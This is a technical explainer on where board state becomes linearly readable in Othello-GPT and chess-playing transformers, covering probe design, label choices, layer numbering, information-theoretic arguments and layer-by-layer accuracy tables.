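# Where board state becomes linearly readable in game-playing transformers, and why readability can fall in later layers

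## The games, the models and the places where a probe reads them

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens and, in the form discussed here, predicts the next one. Researchers have trained small transformers only on lists of moves from board games, mostly Othello and chess. Although the training data never include a board, a probe, which is a simple classifier fitted to the network's internal activations, can identify the contents of nearly every square. The probe's accuracy is modest near the input, rises through the middle layers and then levels off. In some models it falls again before the output.

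Showing that the activations contain enough information to work out the board establishes little, since the moves determine the board and any vector that preserves the moves contains that information. Nanda's blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* points out that a powerful enough probe could extract the moves and replay the game by itself. A linear probe has far less capacity to do this, so linear readability is better evidence that the network has already computed the board state. Even perfect probe accuracy cannot establish whether the network uses the board state to choose its output.

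### Othello

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. The game starts with four discs in the centre, black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps an unbroken line of opposing discs, in any of the eight directions, between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. All trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither side can move.

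If Black opens at C5, the white disc on D5 lies between C5 and E5, so it turns black. White has several replies. A disc on C6 traps D5 along a diagonal and turns it white again, while a disc on C4 traps D4 and turns that white instead. If Black then plays E3, the move flips only E4 after C5, C6. After C5, C4 it also flips D4, which lies on the diagonal between E3 and C5.

Replaying either list under the rules gives exactly one board, but that board can't be calculated by adding up a fixed contribution from each move. If black counts as +1 and white as −1, E3 has to contribute 0 to D4 in the first game, where D4 is black before and after the move, and 2 in the second, where D4 goes from white to black. A move's effect depends on the position it is played in, and over a full game a square can change colour many times without anyone playing on it again.

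Whether a square is empty is much easier to determine than the colour of its disc. A filled square stays filled, so a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its own move appears in the list, which a simple sum over the moves can determine. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which began this line of research, makes the same observation in a footnote.

### Othello-GPT and its relatives

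Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with 8 blocks, 8 attention heads per block and a vector of 512 numbers at every position in the move list. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four centre squares are always occupied). The tokens are only indices and the network starts with random weights, so it has to learn from the games even that C4 is next to B4.

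The training set held 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. These games contain no strategy to learn, so the best possible prediction spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves, which depend on the board. On games held out from training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for the same network before training. Memorizing whole games cannot explain this, because the error rate on the test games rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of the game tree, from the training data. They also trained a version on about 112,000 championship games between human players, after setting aside a fifth of the collection for validation. That version made more errors, with 5.17% of its predictions illegal. Below, "Othello-GPT" means the network trained on random games.

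Later work mostly reuses these weights or copies the design. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a widely used port of the model, which has 25.3 million parameters, 2,048 hidden units in each MLP layer, a window of 59 tokens, and an extra token for a pass. For *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks of the same depth and width on Othello and on variants with altered rules.

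The chess models receive a game one character at a time as text in PGN, the standard notation for chess games, so a single move such as "Nf3" takes several tokens. The board state is ambiguous halfway through a move, and a linear probe can find little board information at some characters. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) therefore reads the chess board only at the periods in the text. In Othello every token is a complete move, so a probe can read the board at each one.

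### Inside a block

The network first turns each move token into a vector, the embedding, which also carries the move's place in the list. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running total kept at each position. Every block then adds to it twice. Write $x_0$ for the embedding and $x_k$ for the residual stream after block $k$, counting blocks from 1. Leaving out the normalisation that precedes each layer, the update is

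$$x_k^{\text{mid}} = x_{k-1} + \text{Attn}_k(x_{k-1})$$

$$x_k = x_k^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}_k(x_k^{\text{mid}})$$

The attention term is a sum over the eight heads. Attention is the only part of a block that moves information between positions, and it can use only the current position and earlier ones. The MLP layer transforms each position's vector separately and nonlinearly. After block 8, a final linear map turns $x_8$ into a score for each possible next move.

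These equations define the sites where a probe can read. It can read the residual stream before block $k$, between the block's attention and its MLP, or after the block. It can also read the output of a single component, such as $\text{MLP}_k(x_k^{\text{mid}})$, before the network adds it to the residual stream. "Before block 5" and "after block 4" name the same vector, so a network with $L$ blocks has $2L+1$ distinct residual-stream sites, 17 in Othello-GPT. Most studies probe only the after-block sites, but the blog post *othello gpt 0* (2025), which works with a smaller board, fits probes at all $2L+1$.

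Since the residual stream is a sum, any linear function of it splits exactly into a part from the embedding and a part from each attention and MLP layer so far. A nonlinear readout does not split this way, which is a large part of why it matters whether a linear one works.

### Probes and labels

To fit a probe, researchers freeze the network, run it on many games, record the activations at one site and train a classifier to predict the board from them. A linear probe for one square computes

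$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(Wx)$$

where $W$ is a 3×512 matrix. Each row of $W$ gives a score for one of three possible contents, and softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. There is one such classifier per square, 64 in all, which comes to 98,304 weights. The nonlinear probe in this literature inserts one hidden layer, $\text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2 x))$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

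Probes are usually scored by per-square accuracy, the share of squares across all test positions for which the probe's most probable answer is correct. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) notes that the maximum is exactly 100%, because the moves determine the board. The baseline is about 53%, the accuracy of a probe that always answers "empty". Even at 99%, a probe gets an average of 0.64 squares wrong per board, and at 91% it gets nearly six wrong. A layer profile plots this accuracy against depth.

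The correct answer for a square depends on the labels. Absolute labels mark each square as black, white or empty. Relative labels mark it as mine, yours or empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. If the absolute label is +1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty, the relative label is the same number when Black is to move and its negative when White is. After C5, C4, E3 in the example above, it is White's turn, so the black disc on D4 is "yours". If White's next move doesn't flip that disc, it becomes "mine" but is still black.

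In practice many researchers get relative labels by flipping the signs at every other position, as *othello gpt 0* does. That shortcut fails once a player forfeits a turn, since the move list does not mark forfeits and the same colour simply moves twice. Cao and colleagues replay each game to find out whose turn it is. (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, have White moving first. Swapping the names of the colours leaves relative labels as they were.)

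Li and colleagues used absolute labels and claimed that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly. Their linear probes had error rates of at least 20% at every layer, only a few points better than linear probes on an untrained network. Their nonlinear probes, which add a hidden layer, got down to 1.7%, but on the untrained network they did hardly better than the linear probes. This contrast is fair evidence that training gave the network information about the board that a nonlinear probe can read, but it is weaker evidence about how the network stores that information.

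In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same weights with relative labels, and a linear probe exceeded 99% accuracy in the deeper layers. They argue that the network does encode the board linearly, but by whose disc is on a square rather than by the disc's colour, which the earlier linear probes were trained to predict.

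### One numbering for the layers

Studies of Othello-GPT agree on how many blocks the model has, but some count them from 1 and others from 0, following TransformerLens, a software library for reading activations. This makes it easy to misidentify a block. For example, the instructions for the code repository *othello gpt probing* describe the setting "--layer 6" as the sixth block, but the library numbers the blocks from 0 to 7, so the setting selects the seventh.

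In the accuracy table of Nanda and colleagues, the relative-label row very probably runs from after block 1 to after block 8, although its columns are labelled $x^0$ to $x^7$ and the text defines $x^0$ as the embedding. The $x^0$ column shows 90.9%, which can hardly come from the embedding, because before the first attention layer the vector at a position carries only the latest move and its place in the list. The same paper reports just 76.8% before block 1 for the easier task of telling empty squares from occupied ones, and a probe that names a square's contents correctly has also solved that task. Hazineh and colleagues, who count blocks from 1, report 90.8% at layer 1, and their relative-label row stays within about 0.1 percentage points of Nanda and colleagues' row across all eight columns. Nanda and colleagues also apply the final output map to $x^{L-1}$, which for eight blocks makes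 $x^7$ the end of the network.

The absolute-label rows of the same table seem to start one step earlier. Their $x^0$ entries are 62.2% for the linear probe and 63.4% for the nonlinear one. These are barely above the 61.8% that comes from ignoring the activations and guessing each square's most common contents at that move number, so $x^0$ in these rows looks like the embedding. The nonlinear $x^1$ entry, 88.6%, also nearly matches the 88.7% that Li and colleagues found after block 1. If so, the same column covers different depths in the absolute-label rows and the others. This is inferred from the printed figures, and the code behind the table could show otherwise.

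| Study | Its label | In this text | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | $x^k$, 1 to 8 | after block $k$ | stated |
| Nanda and colleagues, relative labels | $x^k$, 0 to 7 | after block $k+1$ | inferred from the figures |
| Nanda and colleagues, absolute labels | $x^k$, 0 to 7 | embedding for $x^0$, otherwise after block $k$ | inferred from the figures |
| Hazineh and colleagues | layer $k$, 1 to 8 | after block $k$ | count stated, site implied |
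| Singh and colleagues | end of layer $k$, 0 to 7 | after block $k+1$ | site stated, count clear from usage |
| Cao and colleagues | layer $k$, 0 to 7 | after block $k+1$ | stated |
| Chawla and colleagues | layer $k$, 1 to 8 | after block $k$ | count stated, site implied |
| *How High Is 0.6?* | blocks 5 and 6 | after blocks 5 and 6, or 6 and 7 | unclear |
| Karvonen's chess study | layer $k$ | after block $k$ or $k+1$ | unclear |

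The row for Singh, Wen and colleagues' *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the inference some support. They count layers from 0 and take $x^4$ in the 2023 paper to mean the end of layer four, which is after block 5 here.

This doubt matters little for *How High Is 0.6?*, which probes for absolute labels at block 5 and relative labels at block 6, because accuracy in Othello-GPT hardly changes from one block to the next at that depth. It matters more for the chess study, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). A companion post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, describes the probes' input, the residual stream, as the output of each layer, which suggests that the probes read it after each block. The post does not specify whether layer numbering starts at 0 or 1, so a layer number quoted from the chess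 study may be off by one.

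## Why a readable feature can become less readable in later layers

When accuracy falls in the later layers of a transformer's layer profile, the activations almost certainly still contain the information about the board. Information about earlier moves can enter a position's vector only through attention, and there are good mathematical reasons to think that it is hardly ever lost.

### Where a position gets its information

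The mutual information $I(B;X)$ between a board $B$ and some activations $X$ is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $B$, for an observer with unlimited computing power. The data processing inequality says that further computation cannot increase it. If a network calculates $Z$ from $X$ alone, then

$$I(B;Z) \le I(B;X)$$

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, started from the data processing inequality, which implies that no layer of an image classifier can add information about the correct label that the previous layer lacked. Yet their linear probes became more accurate with depth.

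For a transformer the inequality holds when all positions are taken together. Write $X_k$ for the whole set of residual-stream vectors after block $k$, one for each move so far. Block $k+1$ calculates $X_{k+1}$ from $X_k$ and nothing else, so in Othello-GPT

$$I(B;X_0) \ge I(B;X_1) \ge \dots \ge I(B;X_8)$$

The embeddings $X_0$ contain every move and its place in the list, and the moves determine the board, so the first term is already at its maximum. The blocks can preserve this information about the board or lose some of it.

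The argument applies only to the complete residual stream. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that in a network with skip connections, every path from input to output passes through a layer's activations only if they are taken after the addition. They add that in a transformer, this means taking the vectors of all tokens at that depth. The output of one MLP layer does not meet this condition, because the residual stream bypasses it. Board accuracy measured on the outputs of single components can therefore rise and fall from block to block without violating the inequality.

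A probe takes the vector at one position as input, and that vector can gain information from other positions. At the embedding, the vector for the twentieth move encodes only that move and its position in the sequence. The first attention layer adds information from the nineteen earlier positions, so the data processing inequality does not apply to the twentieth vector alone. Nanda and colleagues measured 76.8% probe accuracy for empty squares before the first attention layer and 98.9% just after it.

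How much information one attention layer can gather depends on the kind of information. *InfoFlow* (2026) finds that after one attention layer, a position retains its own token and, for each head, the token to which that head attends most strongly. The number of parameters needed to retrieve the content of any other particular position grows exponentially with sequence length. Eight heads could therefore retrieve eight separate moves, well short of nineteen. A head can also aggregate over the whole sequence, and a sum over the moves is enough to find the empty squares.

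An MLP layer computes its output at each position from the vector at that position alone. The data processing inequality therefore applies to each position separately, and the layer cannot add information about the board. When a linear probe does better after an MLP layer than before it, the layer must have made information that was already in the vector easier to read linearly.

Later layers could in principle lose information at a token position, because an MLP layer or a normalisation step can map two different vectors to the same one. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, in a standard transformer, two different prompts have probability zero of producing the same final vector. The squared distance between the two final vectors is a function of the network's weights. If the network's components are smooth enough, this function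 is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. It is not zero everywhere, because some choice of weights always separates the prompts. For example, if they first differ at a token before the last, one attention head can be set to look at that token and copy it. Random initial weights therefore avoid the measure-zero set with probability one, and the proof shows that gradient descent cannot move them into it.

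They also searched directly for collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, and found no two prompts that gave the same last-position vector at any layer of any model they tested. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

The theorem requires the MLP layers to use an analytic activation function, such as GELU, the usual choice in GPT-style models like Othello-GPT. The proof covers plain gradient descent, so it may not apply exactly to most transformers, which are trained with adaptive variants such as Adam. The same reasoning should hold for a network cut off after any block. If so, the vector at a single position almost surely identifies the entire move list, and hence the board, from block 1 onwards, even though linear probes reach only about 91% accuracy at block 1. The rise in probe accuracy after that block,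 and any later fall, would then not be changes in information in the strict sense.

However, the theorem guarantees only that two vectors differ, not by how much. Information counts as fully preserved even if the vectors differ only in the tenth decimal place, and rounding could erase that difference. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the differences survive in language models whose weights are stored with as few as four bits, but nobody seems to have run the same test on a game model.

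### Information that a linear probe can use

Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between having information and being able to use it with two versions of a picture of a lion, a dump of the raw bytes and the image itself. The dump contains more information, but only the image would help someone who had to get away in time. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) concludes that, under a mild assumption, contextual word embeddings contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does, so researchers learn nothing new by using a probe to measure that information. It argues that they need a formal definition of how easy the information is to extract.

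Information can be hard to extract from hidden vectors even when they determine it uniquely, and a linear probe applies only one matrix multiplication. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from hidden vectors by trying candidate tokens, running the model on each and checking which one reproduces the observed vector. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. It needs the model's weights and the vectors at every position. Recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the same problem and also attributes the difficulty to computation, since injectivity already ensures a single right answer.

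Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply the definition. Fix a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the observer may use. Write $f[x](y)$ for the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to the answer $y$ after seeing $x$, and $f[\varnothing](y)$ for the probability it assigns after seeing nothing. Then

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

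$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

The first quantity is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family can reach. The second, called $\mathcal V$-information or usable information, is how much seeing $X$ lowers this loss compared with the best prediction made without it. The family must include predictors that ignore their input, as a linear probe $\text{softmax}(Wx+b)$ does when $W$ is zero. If $\mathcal V$ contains every function, $\mathcal V$-information is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains linear predictions with Gaussian error of fixed size, it is the $R^2$ of linear regression multiplied by the total variance of $Y$.

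For board probes, $Y$ is the content of one square, $X$ is the residual stream at one site and $\mathcal V$ is the set of linear probes. Usable information is then the gap in cross-entropy between the best linear probe and the best constant guess. Most studies report accuracy, which is a coarser measure because it stays the same when a probe becomes less confident without changing its answers.

The way transformer components read the residual stream gives a reason to use linear probes. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes giving a probe the same structure as the network component that will read the representation, so that the probe measures what this component could extract. Attention heads and MLP neurons both start with a linear projection of the (normalised) residual stream, so the next layer can pick up a feature that a linear probe can read without computing it first.

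Usable information does not obey the data processing inequality, because processing can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text but is useless to anyone who can't break the code. Decrypting it raises the usable information from almost nothing. *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that this does not really break the inequality, since decryption only makes existing information easier to use. Processing can also reduce usable information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proves that processing can raise or lower a related measure, defined for an agent that learns from limited data.

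A small example shows how linear readability can rise and then fall. Suppose a vector holds two independent signs $u$ and $v$, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the label is their product $s=uv$. A linear probe on $(u,v)$ has exactly zero usable information about $s$, because its best prediction under log loss is to give each answer a probability of one half. (A linear boundary placed by hand can still classify three of the four cases correctly, so accuracy can be above chance even when usable information is zero.) Now let an MLP layer compute the product and write it to a third coordinate. The vector becomes $(u,v,uv)$, and a linear probe can read the label perfectly. If a later layer adds $-uv$ to that coordinate, the vector becomes $(u,v,0)$ and the usable information returns to zero, even though $u$ and $v$ still determine the label.

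An Othello disc, for example, can be labelled by its absolute colour (black or white) or relative to the player whose turn it is (own or opponent's). The absolute label is the relative label multiplied by a sign for whose turn it is, so the two carry the same information once the turn is known. But at the same depth, linear probes on Othello-GPT score above 99% on relative labels and about 75% on absolute ones.

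Researchers fit a new linear probe at each site, and it can undo any invertible linear change to the board representation. If a later block rotates the representation, stretches it, or moves it to other directions, a probe from an earlier layer would fail badly, but a new one would still work. For the best linear probe to do worse, the later blocks must have flattened the directions that held the signal or mixed the signal with something a linear map can't separate from it.

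### What the skip connection preserves

Each transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, whereas each layer of an ordinary deep network replaces the previous layer's output and loses any feature it doesn't maintain. A board representation that is complete after block 5 of Othello-GPT therefore remains one term of the sum at the end of the network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) state in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that what one layer writes persists until another layer actively deletes it. When readability declines, later layers must have added terms that cancel the board signal or obscure it.

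Elhage and colleagues expected some cancellation because space in the residual stream is scarce. In language models, they saw hints that some neurons and heads read a piece of information and write its negative to free the space, which they call memory management. In Othello-GPT, the eight MLP layers have a total of 16,384 hidden units, which all communicate through the same 512 dimensions. The board alone could occupy 128 of those dimensions, since each of the 64 squares has three possible states, which take two directions to represent.

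Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, measured one clear case in a four-block language model with the same width as Othello-GPT. They used the projection ratio

$$\text{PR}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

which gives the proportion of a vector $b$ that is present in a vector $a$. With $b$ as the output of one attention head in block 1 and $a$ as the residual stream, the ratio was about 1 from the moment the head wrote its output until the end of block 2. After the attention layer of block 3 it was 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads were writing in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of the original output. To check that this was a response to the first head, the researchers subtracted its output from what the six heads read and copied, and the ratio then stayed at 0.91.

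This shows that a transformer can learn to erase a head's output. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes from one head in one model trained on text and code. Erasing the output doesn't mean the information is gone, because two blocks could read it before it was erased and store their results elsewhere.

Overshadowing a feature may be easier than cancelling it. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that the length of GPT2-XL's residual-stream vector grows by about 4.5% per layer, or roughly a factor of eight over the model's 48 layers. The paper's preferred explanation is that normalisation rescales the vector before each layer reads it, so existing features are hard to cancel exactly but easy to overshadow with slightly larger new ones. The old feature then makes up a smaller share of what a component reads after normalisation.

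A growing vector does not by itself make a feature harder for a probe to read. The simplest case has one dimension. Let the label be $s=+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the probe see

$$x = a s + \sigma z$$

where $a$ is the size of the signal, $z$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. The best guess is the sign of $x$, and it is right with probability $\Phi(a/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With $a=3$ and $\sigma=1$ the accuracy is 99.87%. Suppose later blocks add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.66, which brings $\sigma$ to 1.2. The accuracy drops to $\Phi(2.5)$, or 99.38%. The signal is exactly as large as before and nothing has erased any of it, but the probe makes more than four times as many errors. Over 64 such labels the average number of mistakes goes from 0.09 to 0.40.

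If later blocks had instead doubled both $a$ and $\sigma$, accuracy would not have moved. Only the ratio matters.

A transformer's residual stream contains no random noise, of course. The part of $x$ that behaves like noise for one square is made of other features, such as other squares or partly computed legal moves. This makes a difference in more than one dimension, because the probe may be able to see those features too. Let $x = s\mu + \varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is now a signal vector and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A probe that scores $w^\top x$ is right with probability

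$$\Phi\left(\frac{w^\top\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right)$$

and the best choice, $w=\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, achieves

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu}\right)$$

The inverse covariance lets a probe cancel noise. For example, suppose the whole signal is in the first of two coordinates, $\mu=(3,0)$, and both coordinates have noise with standard deviation 1.2 and correlation 0.8. The second coordinate alone contains no information about $s$. But the best probe subtracts 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first, which reduces the noise from 1.2 to 0.72 and raises accuracy from 99.38% to 99.998%.

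The amount that the last blocks write therefore doesn't explain a decline by itself. If a late block writes a legal-move feature partly along the direction for D4, and the same feature is cleanly present in another direction, the best linear probe subtracts it and loses no accuracy. Interference lowers the best linear probe's accuracy only when the interfering writes can't be predicted linearly from the rest of the vector. That becomes more likely when the network packs more features into the stream than the stream has dimensions.

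### What reads the last residual stream

The mechanisms described so far could make a feature less readable in later layers. Whether the training loss penalizes this decline depends on which later computations use the vector.

In Othello-GPT, blocks 6, 7 and 8 build on the stream after block 5 at the same position. At every later position, the attention layer of block 6 can read that stream directly, and those of blocks 7 and 8 can read whatever remains of it. An error there may therefore spoil many predictions, and the training loss on all of them penalizes it. After the attention layer of block 8 has run, the stream at each position affects only the prediction at that position, so any board detail it still carries can't help later positions. Only the block's MLP and the final output map (the unembedding) still read the stream at that point, and after the MLP only the unembedding does.

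Chawla and colleagues saw a consequence of this when they edited activations to switch a model from one version of the game to another. Edits at layers 1 to 7 switched the rest of the computation to the new version, and the model played it about equally well at every stage of the game. An edit at layer 8 was too late to do more than relabel the output, and it worked less and less well as the game went on.

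Predicting the next move in a random game does not require the full board state, because the ideal output depends only on which moves are legal, and many boards share the same legal moves. For example, if a disc's row, column and both diagonals are completely full, its colour cannot affect the legality of any move, now or later, because no empty square lies in line with it. The training loss therefore does not reward keeping that colour readable in the last residual stream.

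*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tests this argument on artificial sequences with known hidden states. A belief state is the probability distribution over hidden states that an ideal observer would hold after seeing the tokens so far. In one process, which emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or, different belief states often lead to the same next-token prediction. Linear regression could not recover the geometry of those belief states from the final residual stream, but it could from several layers combined ($R^2=0.95$). In another process, Mess3, the geometry was present in the final residual stream. The first result is close to a direct demonstration that a network can compute a distinction, hold it in the middle layers and no longer have it in linear form once only the next-token prediction matters. However, the sequences are far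 simpler than Othello games, and the first process has only 36 belief states.

The drop in board-state readability in later layers contrasts with what Alain and Bengio found in image classifiers, where probe error fell almost continuously up to the last layer. In ResNet-50, it fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they probed. But their probes predicted the labels the network was trained to output. Training directly optimizes the last layer to make those labels linearly separable, and any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. Othello-GPT is trained to predict moves, so the linear readability of board state is a by-product at every layer. The legality of each move should instead keep getting more readable up to the last layer.

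Readability does not have to fall in later layers. The output map turns 512 numbers into 60 scores, or 61 with a token for passing, so at least 451 dimensions of the normalised vector have no effect on the scores. Old board detail can stay in those dimensions with almost no harm to the predictions. It takes up some of the vector's length, so normalisation shrinks everything else a little, but the layers can compensate by writing slightly larger values. Erasing the detail would take dedicated weights that the network could use for something else. We should therefore expect some models to lose board detail in late layers and others to keep nearly all of it. The losses measured in Othello-GPT are about a tenth of a percentage point or less.

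Board detail may fade because the output no longer needs it, but how well this explains a decline depends on where the decline starts. The argument holds strictly only after the last attention layer, and it weakens quickly in earlier layers. It cannot fully explain the decline in language models like the six in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), where probe accuracy peaks between 21% and 52% of the way through the network, with many attention layers still to come. If the explanation is right for board state, accuracy should fall mostly on squares that don't affect the legal moves and hold up on those that do. Averaging over all squares would hide this difference.

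### Telling the causes apart

Accuracy alone cannot identify the cause of a decline. In the one-dimensional example, more noise reduced accuracy from 99.87% to 99.38%. Cancelling a sixth of the signal, so that $a$ falls from 3 to 2.5 while $\sigma$ stays at 1, also reduces it to 99.38%. In the two-dimensional example, a badly fitted probe that does not subtract the second coordinate scores 99.38% too, although the best linear readout scores 99.998%.

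In that last case, linear decodability doesn't change. Alain and Bengio note that fitting a linear softmax probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. It can still stop too early or have too little data. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information from a sample. The bound typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many examples. Probes on deeper layers may need more data or more training steps than probes on earlier ones, so a study that uses the same amount of both for every layer could find a decline that isn't there.

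The causes can also occur together. Cancellation usually comes with a change of format, because the vector almost surely still identifies the moves after the readable copy of the board is gone. But each cause should have an effect that the others do not. In the table, a square's gap is the difference between the average activation when its disc is mine and the average when it is yours.

| Candidate cause | What happens in the residual stream | Observation that would point to it |
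|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | A later component writes the negative of the board signal | The gap shrinks. The component's output has a negative projection on the earlier signal, and hiding the signal from that component restores the gap |
| Interference | The signal keeps its size, but other writes vary along the same directions | The gap stays the same while the spread around each average grows, even along the direction of the best probe |
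| Change of format | The board remains recoverable, but only by a nonlinear calculation | Linear accuracy falls while a nonlinear probe at the same site holds steady and far outperforms the same probe on an untrained network |
| Probe-fitting error | Nothing relevant changes, and the fitted probe misses the best linear readout | The decline shrinks or disappears with more data, longer training or different optimiser settings |

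## Layer-by-layer probe accuracy in Othello models

With relative labels, a linear probe reads about 91% of squares correctly after the first block of an ordinary Othello model and about 99.5% after the sixth. Accuracy rises by at most 0.2 percentage points after that, and any drop at the very end is 0.1 points or less. Readability falls more for the absolute colour of each disc and for which discs the last move flipped.

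Nanda and colleagues fitted a separate probe at each site. They had 3.5 million training games, though the probes converged after about 100,000 samples, and they tested on 1,000 held-out games. Hazineh and colleagues trained a new 8-block network on random games, so their results come from different weights. Cao and colleagues probed a port of Othello-GPT on 1,000 held-out games and report accuracy after each of the last three blocks. The table also includes nonlinear probes on absolute labels from Nanda and colleagues and from Li and colleagues, with error rates converted to accuracies.

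Each column number is the block after which the probe reads. The figures are F1 scores for flipped discs and percentages of squares read correctly for everything else.

| Study | Probe and target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | linear, relative labels | 90.9 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| Hazineh and colleagues | linear, relative labels | 90.8 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
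| Cao and colleagues | linear, relative labels | – | – | – | – | – | 99.40 | 99.48 | 99.43 |
| Nanda and colleagues | linear, flipped discs (F1) | 74.8 | 85.8 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.3 |
| Nanda and colleagues | nonlinear, absolute labels | 88.6 | 93.3 | 96.3 | 97.5 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.3 | – |
| Li and colleagues, random games | nonlinear, absolute labels | 88.7 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
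| Li and colleagues, championship games | nonlinear, absolute labels | 87.2 | 89.7 | 90.5 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 87.6 |

### The rise and the plateau

The two complete relative-label profiles never differ by more than 0.1 points, although they come from separately trained networks. Singh and colleagues also measured 99.4% accuracy after block 6, with probes trained on 50,000 games and tested on 10,000.

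Accuracies close to 100% make the improvement between layers look smaller than it is. For Nanda and colleagues' relative-label probes, the error rates after blocks 1 to 7 are 9.1, 5.2, 2.8, 1.7, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4%. Each block from the second to the seventh removes between a third and a half of the remaining errors, and the average number of wrong squares per board falls from 5.8 to about 0.26. The improvement stops at block 8, and one block earlier in Hazineh and colleagues' network.

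Most errors in early layers concern who owns a disc, because a probe can already distinguish empty squares from occupied ones almost perfectly after the first attention layer. With about 47% of squares occupied on average, this means the probe assigns the wrong owner to roughly one disc in six after block 1 and fewer than one in a hundred after block 7.

Nanda and colleagues also found that probes fitted at different layers point in similar directions, which they take as evidence that the blocks refine a single representation step by step. To look for a second representation, Singh and colleagues removed the two directions that a probe uses for each square from the activations after block 6, then trained new probes on what was left. The new probes scored 33%, which they describe as random. Always answering "empty" would normally score about 53%, so the 33% figure presumably gives the three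 classes equal weight. If the network keeps no second linear copy of the board, a later block that disturbs these directions will lower probe accuracy unless it also writes the board somewhere else.

The network's move predictions keep improving after the board probe's accuracy levels off. Nanda and colleagues applied the final output map to the residual stream after each block and counted how often the top prediction was illegal. The rate was 21.5% after block 1, 4.9% after block 5, 1.5% after block 6, 0.4% after block 7 and 0.1% after block 8. Over the last block, illegal predictions fell by about three quarters while the board probe got no better. This fits the expectation that training favours readable legal moves over a readable board at the end of the network. Because they used the same output map after every block instead of fitting a probe to each, the early figures probably understate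 how accurately a fitted linear probe could identify legal moves there.

An average over whole games also hides a difference between early and late positions. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which the probes classified all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest at which the output map ranked every legal move above every illegal one. From about move 30, the output map sometimes ranked the moves correctly at an earlier layer than the probes got the whole board right, and this became more common as the game went on. In a growing share of late positions, the probes did not get the whole board right at any layer.

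The pattern persisted when Nanda and colleagues required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that make each legal move legal. The network may be able to predict late moves from something simpler than the full board, which would make an exact board largely unnecessary. It may also fail to compute the late board accurately and use something simpler instead. They don't settle which explanation is right.

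### The size of the drop after block 8

Cao and colleagues call their accuracy profile flat across the last three blocks, and they chose to read the network after block 6 partly because doing so loses almost no accuracy. Accuracy falls from 99.48% after block 7 to 99.43% after block 8. Their test set has 58 positions from each of 1,000 games, or 58,000 boards and 3,712,000 square readings, so this 0.05-point drop amounts to about 1,860 additional errors.

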